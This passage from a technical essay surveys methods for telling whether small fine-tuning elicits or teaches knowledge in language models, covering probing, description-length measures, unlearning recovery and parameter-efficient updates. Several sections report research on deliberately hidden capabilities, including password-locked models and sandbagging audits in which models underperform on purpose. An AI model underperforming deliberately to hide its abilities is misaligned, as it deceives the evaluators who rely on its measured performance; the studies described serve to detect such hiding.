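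One way to bring the measure closer to the model is to keep the model's own reader fixed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) analyses stitching, in which researchers train a map from one representation to another and then apply a reader built for the second. The paper shows that stitching also measures usable information, where the family of readers consists of the fixed reader, either alone or preceded by any permitted map. Restricting the maps leaves most of the computation to the fixed reader, whereas a powerful enough map can compute the answer itself and output it in whatever form the reader needs.

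Hewitt takes a more generous view, counting a network as knowing whatever it makes easier to predict. He illustrates this with imaginary boxes that receive very hard logic puzzles. One box prints the solution in zeros and ones. Another prints it in two nonsense words, after a coin toss in the factory decided which word stands for 1. A third gives each puzzle an arbitrary serial number. In principle one could recover the solution from any of the boxes, because even the serial number identifies the puzzle. But someone using the third box would still have to solve the puzzle, while someone using the second would need only a trivial translation.

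The box with the nonsense words is a good test of the argument from how little training a readout needs. One solved puzzle is enough to show which word stands for 1, but far too little to teach anyone to solve the puzzles, so the box must have been solving them already. Yet nothing in the box connected its words to zeros and ones before that example. Hewitt deliberately sets aside whether a network uses the information it encodes, since other people may adapt the network to new purposes. But a claim about what blocked the network's own report depends on whether the network uses that information.

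### Counting labels

V-information does not account for the number of examples needed to train a readout. It is defined by the best predictor in the family *V*, so if *V* includes both translations of the nonsense words, the solution counts as fully usable even without examples to show which translation is better. In practice, experimenters must find good weights from data. The error in an estimate of V-information typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and Xu and colleagues' bound on that error is looser for richer families. Other measures quantify how many examples a readout needs.

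Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* starts from a communication problem. Alice has a set of representations with their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of labels with a code that treats all labels as equally likely. Both then train the same probe on that block. Alice encodes the next block with the probe's predictions, using −log₂ *p* bits for a label to which the probe gave probability *p*. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits is the online codelength, which is short if the probe learns to predict the labels from few examples.

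Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real and random part-of-speech tags and found a case in which accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. The codelengths were 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. The probe eventually learned the random tags better, but needed far more data to do it. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

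To see how the measures relate, suppose experimenters have 1,000 labelled examples with two equally common answers. They train the same kind of probe on two representations, A and B, updating it after 10, 100 and 1,000 labels. The table gives the probe's average loss on each new block of examples, measured before it trains on that block.

| Labels | Loss for A (bits per label) | Loss for B (bits per label) |
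|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 90 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Last 900 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| New test examples, after all training | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The online codelength for A is 10 × 1.0 + 90 × 0.5 + 900 × 0.1 = 145 bits. For B it is 10 + 85.5 + 540 = 635.5 bits. Sending the labels without any probe would take 1,000 bits, so both representations shorten the code, and A shortens it much more.

Codelength has the drawback that it depends on the size of the dataset. If some uncertainty always remains, every further label adds to the total, even when the probe has nothing left to learn. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, therefore choose a target loss, ε, and measure the cost of reaching it. Their ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples after which the expected loss on new data is at most ε. Their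 surplus description length adds up only the part of the loss above the target:

*SDL = Σ max(0, L_i − ε)*

where *L_i* is the expected loss at the *i*-th example.

At a target of 0.1 bits, A needs at most 100 examples, though the experimenters did not test it between 10 and 100. Its surplus is 10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.4 = 45 bits. B has not reached the target after 1,000 examples, and its surplus so far is 9 + 76.5 + 450 = 535.5 bits. The correct result for B is "more than 1,000 examples and more than 535.5 bits", because nobody knows how much more data it would need or whether it would ever reach the target.

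Whitney and colleagues found the same situation in real data. They trained probes to recognize handwritten digits from three representations: the features of a network trained on photographs, the raw pixels, and the compressed code of a network trained to reconstruct the digit images. Losses and surpluses are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Representation | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels | Labels to reach a loss of 0.1 | Surplus above 0.1 |
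|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph features | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 | 260.6 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 | 1,837.1 |
| Compressed code | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 | More than 1,704.8 |

The compressed code was best with 60 labels and worst with 31,936. Its surplus of 1,704.8 also looks smaller than that of the pixels, but only the pixels had reached the target. Treating 1,704.8 as the full surplus would make the compressed code look better because it had not reached the target.

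### Excess description length

Surplus description length requires a target that training can reach. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace it with the loss that the trained model actually achieves. They developed the measure for fine-tuning, where the model itself learns to give the answers, and they hope to use it to distinguish elicitation from teaching. Excess description length, or EDL, is

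EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n·L_test(θ∗).

In the sum, ℓ is the model's loss on example *i*, and θ_{i−1} are its weights just before it trains on that example. The sum is therefore an online codelength, except that the model's own initial predictions encode the first label. *L_test(θ∗)* is the final model's average loss on new examples, and *n* is the number of training examples. Training may go over the examples many times, but the sum includes only the losses from the first pass.

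EDL measures how many bits of the training labels the model has turned into better predictions. It is the model's total loss while learning minus the uncertainty that remains at the end, which is the final loss per label times the number of labels. In the example with 1,000 labels, A has an EDL of 145 − 1,000 × 0.1 = 45 bits, and B has an EDL of 635.5 − 1,000 × 0.6 = 35.5 bits.

| Measure | A | B |
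|---|---|---|
| Online codelength | 145 bits | 635.5 bits |
| Examples to reach a loss of 0.1 | 100 | More than 1,000 |
| Surplus description length at 0.1 | 45 bits | More than 535.5 bits |
| Excess description length | 45 bits | 35.5 bits |

B has the lower EDL, despite being worse by every other measure, because it learned less and so its training absorbed less information. At a common target of 0.6 bits, A has the smaller surplus, as expected, with 4 bits after 10 examples against B's 35.5 bits after 100. A low EDL therefore indicates easy access only when the models compared end up performing equally well. Donoway and colleagues attach the same condition when they write that a lower EDL indicates that fewer examples were needed "for a given test performance".

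Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a closely related measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They estimate it most simply as the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is almost the same calculation as EDL. They use it to explain cases like AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero had only the games' short rules and no human games to learn from, so the structure in its large network, which plays better than any person, came from computation.

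Measuring a fine-tuning budget only in labels can be misleading. The labels in a training set can supply only a limited amount of information about the right answers, but they don't limit how much computation the optimizer can do with them or how elaborate the resulting procedure can be.

### What a small EDL can mean

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases to show what EDL does and doesn't measure, including one in which the labels are random. With *k* equally likely labels, a sensible model has a loss of log *k* on each of the *n* training examples and on every test example, so the EDL is *n* log *k* − *n* log *k* = 0. The model may go on to memorize the whole training set, but that doesn't help it with new examples. An EDL near zero can mean that there was nothing to learn or that the model already gave the right answers, and one has to look at the model's performance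 to tell which.

In another case, a single example settles which of many rules applies. Suppose a model is equally likely to follow any of eight rules, and each rule gives a different answer on a certain input. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, so encoding the label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After this example, only one rule remains. If that rule always gives a definite answer, the test loss is zero and the EDL is 3 bits. Those 3 bits may improve every later answer. Donoway and colleagues offer this as an explanation of how elicitation can work with very little data. The model already has the ability, and the example identifies which of its abilities to use.

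They also argue that a yes-or-no label, whose entropy is at most 1 bit, can supply many bits about which rule applies. This is true of a surprising label but not of labels on average, because a label's mutual information with the rule cannot exceed the label's entropy. If one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes" and the rest predict "no", a "yes" supplies 3 bits and leaves one rule, while a "no" supplies only 0.19 bits and leaves seven. Because a "no" is seven times as likely, the average is 0.54 bits. A few yes-or-no labels can therefore select from a small set of rules but, on average, not from a very large one.

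Even so, the set can be large enough to include rules that the model has never carried out. Whitney and colleagues describe a task that extends the XOR example to more bits. In it, *x* is a string of *d* random bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of the bits at certain positions are 1. The learner doesn't know which positions count, and with *d* = 20 there are about a million choices. A learner that finds them by solving a system of equations needs 20 independent examples to label every new string correctly. Its EDL is 20 bits, less than half of A's 45. Yet the label had not been computed in advance, and a linear probe would extract no usable information from the string if two or more positions mattered.

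The learner needed so few examples because its learning method suited the task. A small EDL therefore shows that the learner had few plausible alternatives to choose between at the start. This might be because it already had the relevant abilities, or because its learning method strongly favours the right kind of rule. Connecting a pattern of activity to a word may also be a choice among few alternatives, in which case training could create that connection from little data even if it did not exist before.

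Donoway and colleagues expect changes in EDL per example over the course of training to help distinguish teaching from elicitation where total EDL doesn't. In their model of teaching, a task depends on *K* separate concepts, and each example reveals one of them at random. EDL per example rises at first, because a model that knows more of the concepts can make better use of what it has learned. It peaks at about 1.79*K* examples, then falls as more examples repeat known concepts. For elicitation, they expect EDL per example to fall from the start. Later experiments on language models test these predictions, but the formula suggests a limit. When *K* = 1, the first example teaches the only concept, and EDL per example falls from then on. If a model lacks just one connection, teaching it that connection would therefore look like elicitation.

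The format of the answers can also inflate the EDL. Suppose the training answers all have the form "The answer is X". The model learns the fixed words within a few examples but may take much longer to learn what X should be, so the early drop in loss mostly reflects the format. If the loss on the fixed words is 12 bits in the first example and almost zero afterwards, they add about 12 bits to the EDL that are unrelated to the model's access to X. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

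Questions about internal states are especially prone to this problem because an untrained model's wording may not match the answers the experimenter accepts. A model that describes an injected state as "a kind of heaviness" may need only a few examples to learn that the expected answer is "sadness". Its rapid improvement would then be evidence that it could already put the state into words but had not learned the experimenter's labels. Scoring only the answer word doesn't remove this effect, because the score still depends on which label the model uses. Experimenters can reduce the effect by listing the permitted answers in the prompt before they measure anything.

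### The optimizer, the learning rate and the starting model

Donoway and colleagues show that EDL can depend on the training method, even when the labels and the starting model are the same. In their example, a model is trained twice, with one learning rate a tenth of the other. The slower run has higher losses during its first pass through the data, so its codelength is longer. If both runs eventually reach the same final loss, the slower one has the higher EDL, although both learned the same thing.

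Suppose that A's probe had learned more slowly, with losses of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 bits on the three blocks, but that further passes through the data had still brought the test loss down to 0.1. Its EDL would be 10 + 72 + 180 − 100 = 162 bits instead of 45, even though the representation is the same. Whitney and colleagues' measures have the same weakness because they also depend on the probe's design and training method. A comparison between two models is informative only if the experimenters train both probes the same way, preferably at several learning rates in case one rate suits one model better.

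EDL also varies by chance, depending on which examples are drawn and in what order. This variation grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so it shrinks relative to the size of the dataset. The estimates are therefore least reliable for small training sets, which matter most to arguments based on how little training a readout needs. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty with the result.

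EDL depends on the starting model's initial predictions, which determine how many bits the first labels take to encode. Suppose a question has four possible answers. One model has a complete route to the right answer, but it has learned to deny having internal states and gives the right answer a probability of only 0.001. The first label then takes about 10 bits to encode, and if that one example is enough to remove the denial, the EDL is 10 bits. Another model has no route and guesses evenly among the four answers, so each label takes 2 bits. If it needs four examples to build the route, the EDL is 8 bits. The first model has the higher EDL even though it already had the route and needed fewer examples.

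## Tests on models whose hidden knowledge was planted or suppressed

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model knew before the training, so it is hard to check what success after a little training shows. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability in a model themselves, or by comparing a model that once learned something with a model that never did. They can then see how often a little training succeeds when the knowledge is present and when it is absent.

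### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. They fine-tuned each model to imitate a strong model's answers with the password and a much weaker model's answers without it. Entering the password shows that the model still has the ability, and the score with the password is a ceiling for judging other ways of recovering it.

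The password itself must not supply the ability. A fixed password is too small to hold the answers, but some prompts are large enough. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a 100-token prompt, optimized by computer, that seemed to bring back lost answers. They estimate that such a prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, and that writing out the correct answers would take only about 1,430.

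Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models, without the password, on good answers to four kinds of task: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in programs, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The exam questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written solution is more informative than the letter of a correct option, and harder to memorize. Judged by the number of examples needed, the exam knowledge would therefore seem much less accessible than the programming ability, although the same method had hidden both.

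The quality of the examples also mattered. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below their ceiling, even with more examples.

When explaining faulty programs, the locked model scored well below the ceiling even after training on good reference explanations, which it seems to have been unable to imitate closely. Its score came very close to the ceiling when the researchers trained it on answers from the strong model it had originally imitated. An experimenter with only reference explanations would have underestimated the model, no matter how many they had.

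Examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. Examples from one exam subject usually did the same for other subjects, even when each had its own password. The output-block hypothesis predicts that recovery will spread in this way, but such spread is not a reliable sign of a block. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found almost no spread in a model that underperformed on only one task. They also saw a model with nothing hidden improve on one task after training on another.

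How hard it is to recover a hidden ability depends on how the experimenters hid it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models needed two to four times as much data to recover to the same extent if they had learned the password lock from the start of training rather than later, through fine-tuning. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) developed another method of hiding abilities, which resisted recovery better than a password lock. On a programming task, neither prompting nor adding vectors to the model's internal activity brought the ability back, but fine-tuning did. Anyone who had tried only the first two methods would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't program.

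### Thin changes over an intact capability

Fine-tuning can also hide an ability by accident. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small transformers they had pretrained to count letters in strings. They fine-tuned a model to count the letter *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. The model could therefore get every training answer right by counting the *a*s, as it had learned to do in pretraining, and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such an added step a wrapper.

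They looked for the wrapper in three ways, in models whose pretraining had rarely involved counting *b*:

- **Pruning.** After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the model's ability to count *a* and reduced its accuracy at counting *b*.
- **Probing.** A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the model's intermediate layers.
- **Retraining.** The model relearned to count *a* perfectly in about 3,000 iterations. A comparison model that had only ever learned to count *b* needed 4,500, and got there only at a higher learning rate.

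The pruning result is the best evidence for an output block. Deleting a few neurons is unlikely to build a path from the count to the answer, so most of that path must have been there already. The retraining result is much weaker evidence, because 3,000 iterations is fairly close to 4,500. The gap was wider when pretraining had included plenty of practice at counting *b*, because the model then recovered within 100 to 1,000 iterations.

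Something similar can happen in a full-sized language model after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. In *Representational Inertia* (2026), replacing one block of layers in such a model with the block from before unlearning raised its accuracy on the targeted questions to as much as 63%. The restored block could have contained some of the knowledge itself, but an adjustment computed from the unlearned model alone also recovered part of the lost accuracy.

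### Comparison with models that never learned

Jain and colleagues also tested small language models that write children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. Their control was a model pretrained on stories without twists. The table shows the percentage of stories that a classifier judged to have a twist, for one of the three suppression methods. At the start of retraining, the models suppressed with this method wrote twists as often as the control did.

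| Iterations of retraining | Twists suppressed, higher learning rate (%) | Twists suppressed, lower learning rate (%) | No twists in pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 56 | 44 | 31 |
| 300 | 69 | 81 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 81 | 81 |

After 300 iterations, the models that had once learned to write twists were 25 and 37 percentage points ahead of the control. After 3,000 they were no longer ahead, so an experimenter who tested only then would have found that training succeeds whether or not the model ever had the ability. The individual figures are rough, since almost all the percentages that Jain and colleagues report for this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories.

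*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a larger difference. A model that had learned some material and then gone through unlearning returned to its original level within 50 steps of fine-tuning, or about 13 million tokens of the material. A model pretrained on data with the material filtered out took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. The 50-step result would be hard to interpret alone, but the comparison is good evidence that the unlearning left much of the material in place.

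However, a model can need even more training than one whose pretraining data was filtered. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical text out of a model's pretraining data and also trained the model, during pretraining, to resist learning such text. At every model size tested, catching up with an unfiltered model took more than twice as much medical text for this model as for one with filtering alone. Both models lacked the knowledge, so the extra text reflects how hard this one was to teach. Even a comparison with an untaught model can therefore mislead if the two models differ in how readily they learn.

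### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to counting steps or examples because there is usually no reliable baseline. If a model gives a fact correctly after a certain number of steps, the number alone doesn't show whether the training uncovered the fact or taught it. Their alternative is never to train the model on the facts used to test it:

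1. The researchers collect facts that nobody could work out from one another.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all of these facts, which lowers the model's accuracy on them.
3. They retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, or 628 in their experiments.
4. They test it on the remaining 157.

For example, researchers might retrain the model on the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, then test it on the year *Pac-Man* came out. The second date can't be inferred from the first, so if the model now picks 1980 from the four options more often than chance, the information must have survived in its weights.

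Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining. They then retrained the unlearned model and the original model in the same way, and divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts by the original's. This recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

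The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a model that had lost every fact would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is still 81% of the way from guessing to the original score.

As a check, the researchers made up names and birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on the held-out birth years never rose above 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. So on these questions, practice with the format and with other birth years taught the model very little about the ones it hadn't seen.

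This control is stronger than a count of examples because the retraining data don't contain the answers. The experimenters can therefore train for as long as they like, whereas with a count, every further example makes it more likely that the training taught the fact. Longer training also helps against methods that merely make a model slower to learn.

The design depends on the facts being independent, which is hard to guarantee. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before anyone had written the facts, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions about other fictitious authors improved significantly, although it could not have known anything about them. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the questions. Deeb and Roger's control covered only the invented birthdays. They could not run an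 equivalent for the facts from pretraining, because the model had already learned those, so the 88% figure depends on how carefully they chose facts that share little information.

When facts do predict one another, experimenters can subtract the part that a model could have inferred. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, did this for knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts about people, places and things. They gave the same further training to an unlearned model and to a model built from scratch without the deleted facts, and counted only

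*leakage = (gain of the unlearned model) − (gain of the model that never had the facts)*.

Two recent unlearning methods leaked deleted facts in every setting tested. The model without the deleted facts also recovered some of them by inference. Those inferences would have looked like hidden knowledge in a simple before-and-after comparison.

A negative result on the unrelated-facts test is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the invented birthdays and then applied the same three unlearning methods. With two of them, the recovery rate and therefore the accuracy were below 35%, close to the 31.2% accuracy of the model that never saw the birthdays. The unlearning may have removed the birthdays, or it may have hidden each one separately, in which case retraining on some would not recover the others. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the dataset, since retraining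 did recover the birthdays with an earlier version that had a few duplicate names.

To test the method on knowledge they knew was present, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half kept what it had learned. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

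Deeb and Roger think retraining works because it reverses a general tendency to withhold the facts. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) supports this with measurements of the weights. The researchers erased one concept from a network and then fine-tuned the network on unrelated concepts. The erased concept returned, and nearly all of the relevant change in the weights was in the opposite direction to the change that had erased it.

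### What a cheap success is worth

These experiments help to estimate how much a cheap success should change someone's mind. Let *E* be the event that a small amount of training makes the model give the information. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

*odds after E = odds before E × P(E | present) / P(E | absent)*.

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that a small amount of training succeeds in 90% of cases where the knowledge is present and in 30% of cases where it is absent but easy to learn. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a success should move someone from even odds to a 75% probability that the knowledge was present. If the same training succeeds in only 5% of the cases where the knowledge is absent, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to about 95%. The success rate on models that have the knowledge is the same in both examples, so that rate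 alone doesn't determine how strong the evidence is.

By the same rule, with rates of 90% and 5%, a failure would lower the probability from 50% to about 10%. But if the knowledge were so well hidden that a small amount of training recovered it only 40% of the time, a failure would lower the probability only to 39%. *The Elicitation Game* matters here because it shows that recovery can be difficult even when an ability is certainly there.

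Greenblatt and colleagues' main experiments bear on only the first rate, because every model they locked had the ability. They found that a few good examples were usually enough to recover it, while weak ones often fell short. The story models without twists and the models with filtered pretraining data bear on the second rate, but they show how quickly a few models learned, not how often training succeeds across many kinds of knowledge. Deeb and Roger come closer to measuring both rates for their own test, reporting 83% accuracy on birthdays they knew to be present and 31.2% on birthdays the model had never seen. These are accuracies within single models, so they too can't be used directly in the formula.

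Taylor and colleagues tested both kinds of model in a more recent experiment. One team prepared ten models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify them. Training on a single correct example restored full performance in every underperforming model. It also raised the scores of some ordinary models, sometimes by about 10 percentage points, so those models seemed to have been hiding something. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models are too few to estimate error rates.

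Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) measured both rates for facts that nobody had hidden, in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the code numbers of 800 medical terms. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times and counted a code as half-known if at least one answer was right but the model's most probable answer was wrong. The model took an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn the half-known codes and 11.4 to learn the others.

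After 20 passes, the model had learned 98.4% of the half-known codes and 69.7% of the others, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. The averages imply that only about 8% of the codes were half-known, so a code the model had learned by the end still had only about a 10% chance of having been half-known at the start. Even with a 50% prior, the chance would rise only to 59%. Learning a code early is better evidence, because most of the unknown codes took much longer. The comparison is imperfect because a code that never came up in 50 attempts might still have been encoded in some form.

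### How planted cases differ from natural gaps

Deliberately hidden abilities may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock can depend on one simple rule, whereas other causes of poor performance may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. They had also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to recover than one the models had not been trained on. The locks were also fragile, since in two of the four tasks performance rose slightly even when the researchers trained a locked model on more of the weak answers it was already giving.

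Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises a further problem. Experimenters can only check recovery up to a level of performance they have already seen. They can see how well a locked model performs by giving it the password. When a gap between ability and performance arises naturally, there is no password, so a model that improves after training might still be well short of what it can do.

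Planted gaps may also have a common cause that natural gaps lack. Unlearning and password locks act on many facts at once, so reversing the change for some facts tends to reverse it for the rest. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found very little of this spread among natural gaps. After they trained a model on the codes of 400 terms from genetics, it got right only 22 of 379 other codes that it had been getting wrong, and most of those 22 were half-known. If natural gaps usually arise one fact at a time, the unrelated-facts test will miss many of them.

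For the representation-report gap, the most important difference between these experiments is whether the model is known to have a complete path from the hidden content to its answers. A password-locked model has one, because it answers well when given the password. The facts in Deeb and Roger's main experiments also had one, since the model could state them before the unlearning. An injected state may have no such path, so Ferrara's experiment resembles the others only in that the content is known to be present.

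The rates discussed so far compare knowledge that is present with knowledge that is absent. Distinguishing an output block from a missing route requires a different second rate, which is how often a little training succeeds when the information is encoded but has no path to words. If that rate were also 90%, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and success after a little training would not favor an output block over a missing route.

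None of these studies measured that rate. A first test could use Rubin and colleagues' early copy of OLMo 3, which encoded the location of the disturbed sentence but may well have had no route to report it. If training a small adapter were enough to make it answer correctly, that would suggest that building a missing route can take as little training as removing a block.

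## How small a fine-tuning budget can be

Ferrara's rank-16 adapter is small next to the model it modifies, but researchers have trained useful updates thousands of times smaller, some consisting of a few dozen numbers. Such an update looks far too small to have put anything new into a model. That impression is the main source of the argument that if a readout needs little training, the information was already in the model.

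### Intrinsic dimension

The idea began with a puzzle about ordinary fine-tuning. Models with hundreds of millions of weights learn new tasks from a few thousand examples, which seem far too few to settle so many weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that training needs very little of that freedom. They kept the pretrained weights θ₀ and trained only a short list *z* of *d* new numbers:

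*θ = θ₀ + Pz*

Here *P* is a fixed random matrix. Each number in *z* shifts every weight in the model according to its own random pattern, and training sets only the size of each shift. The intrinsic dimension, *d*₉₀, is the smallest *d* at which the model reaches 90% of its full fine-tuning score.

To judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, the 2019 model RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers, which fit in less than a kilobyte. The smaller and older BERT-Base needed 1,608. Both figures are upper limits, since random patterns are unlikely to be the best ones. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a model from scratch and found that *d*₉₀ for six tasks fell steadily during pretraining, although the pretraining data did not include the tasks.

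The 90% criterion is easier to meet than it sounds, because it includes the accuracy available from guessing. If full fine-tuning scores 85% on a task with two equally common answers, the target is 76.5%. Guessing scores 50%, so meeting the target requires only about three-quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing (26.5 of 35 points).

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret *d* as the length of a description of the task for someone who already has the model, so pretraining shortens the description. A description can be short because the model can already do the task or because it has good parts from which a solution is easy to assemble, and the falling curve is consistent with both.

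### From a hundred weights to thirteen

An earlier study led by Elizabeth Donoway, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), trained randomly chosen parameters and left the rest of the model alone. It measured how much of the gap to full fine-tuning they closed:

*gap recovered = (score after the small update − score before) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before)*

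Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across model families, sizes and kinds of task.

An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relation between the number of parameters and the share of the gap recovered. For example, if the curve is fitted to the logarithm of the number of parameters, and 100 parameters recover 50% of the gap and 10,000 recover 95%, then 10 parameters would recover 19% and 1,000 would recover 81%. Such a curve does not mark a point where elicitation ends and teaching begins, so the number of parameters a model "needs" depends on the score the experimenter requires.

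Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their adapter spreads these few parameters over all the layers through fixed random matrices. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes the model's attempts at a problem more probable when they reach the right final answer. With 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

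How impressive this is depends on the starting score. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in one comparison and 88.2% in another, with the second figure taken from an earlier publication. Training the 13 numbers adds less than four points to that second figure. The gains are larger on harder tests. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full fine-tuning reached 55.2%.

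Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply that the model already had the answers. A model that writes out more steps can use each result in the next, so an update that only encourages longer solutions could lead to an answer that the model had not computed before it began to write.

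### Bits learned in elicitation and in teaching

Donoway and colleagues' theory of excess description length (EDL) predicted that EDL per example falls from the start in elicitation but rises at first in teaching. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports this difference in language models. When the model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of its best performance. Teaching took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

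Inferring prior ability from fast learning would make the classification circular, so Donoway and colleagues varied prior ability directly. In one experiment, they taught a model multiplication written with an operator sign before training it on the target task. The earlier training cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the EDL curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to almost zero, as the theory predicts.

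This is good evidence that the model needed little training because of its prior knowledge. It is less helpful for distinguishing an output block from a missing route. The mention of operator notation suggests that the target task presented multiplication in a form the early lesson had not used. If so, the model had the skill but may not yet have connected it to that form. Training would then have had to make the connection, which would still count as elicitation in this experiment.

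### The length of the shortest program

Counting examples and counting parameters give budgets in different units. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert both to bits. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. Conditional complexity, *C(T_δ | θ)*, is the same length when the program may use a model's weights θ for free. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

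*I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)*

No procedure can compute these shortest lengths in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. The first contains a prompt, the second contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering, and the third contains the weights of an adapter. Standard software libraries don't count towards a program's length.

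On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. None of the pretrained models tested had scored above 29.6% without help. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, and stored examples worked best among those of middle length. Adapters were competitive only among the longest, so an adapter's size is often a poor estimate of how much information a model needs. Fine-tuning on stored examples may change every weight, but anyone with the original model can reproduce the changes from the examples and the training code.

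Comparing stages of training shows how the cost changes:

| Olmo3-7B | Best score on GSM8K | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.1% | No program tested did better |
| After pretraining | 67.6% | About 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) |
| After post-training | Higher than after pretraining | Little gain beyond 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) |

Post-training is the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. With pretraining alone, good performance was possible but required a large program. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the score stopped rising only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that after post-training, less than a kilobyte is enough for strong performance. They note that post-training had included the GSM8K training problems for both models, which may explain part of the drop in program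 size.

The argument from small training runs takes the starting model as fixed and considers what the last run could have added. These measurements show that an earlier, much larger run can be what makes a small final run sufficient. They also weaken the intuition that anything a model learned in pretraining must take little training to extract, since the pretrained SmolLM3 needed gigabytes of further information to reach its best score.

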